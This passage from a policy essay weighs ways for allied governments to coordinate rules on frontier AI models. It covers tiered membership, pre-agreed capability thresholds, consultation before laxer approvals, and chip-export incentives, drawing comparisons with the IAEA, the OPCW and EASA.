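Tiers of membership would let an inner group adopt strict rules while other countries only shared information. Some international bodies already give certain members a larger role or make decisions without consensus. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons makes most decisions by a two-thirds majority. Tiers would be harder to use for AI because an inner group would regulate few frontier models without the United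 States, but might adopt only the rules that Washington already accepted if the United States joined.

If allies agreed on thresholds in advance, they would have to decide how to respond before they knew which company's model was in question. Mengesha suggests that companies could also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act once a model crossed the threshold. But a threshold is hard to set well, because false alarms destroy its credibility if it is too low and the danger grows unnoticed if it is too high.

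Consultation would work better if it applied only to decisions that are laxer than a partner's. If Britain refused to approve a model because its safeguards were weak, Japan would have to hear the British evidence before approving the same model. But if Britain had approved it, Japan could still suspend it at once, as EASA did with the 737 MAX. The weakness is that a government under commercial pressure can hear the evidence and approve the model anyway.

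Belfield proposes a strong form of compensation, in which only countries with properly certified AI rules could import the most advanced chips. This might attract smaller countries. But American firms design most of these chips, so the allies could hardly use them to win over the United States, the member they most need to persuade. Nor could they easily pay American developers for months of lost sales. They could offer one widely accepted test in place of several, and perhaps quicker access to government contracts. The main objection to any such offer, as in the three-ally example, is that it rewards members for exaggerating their reluctance.
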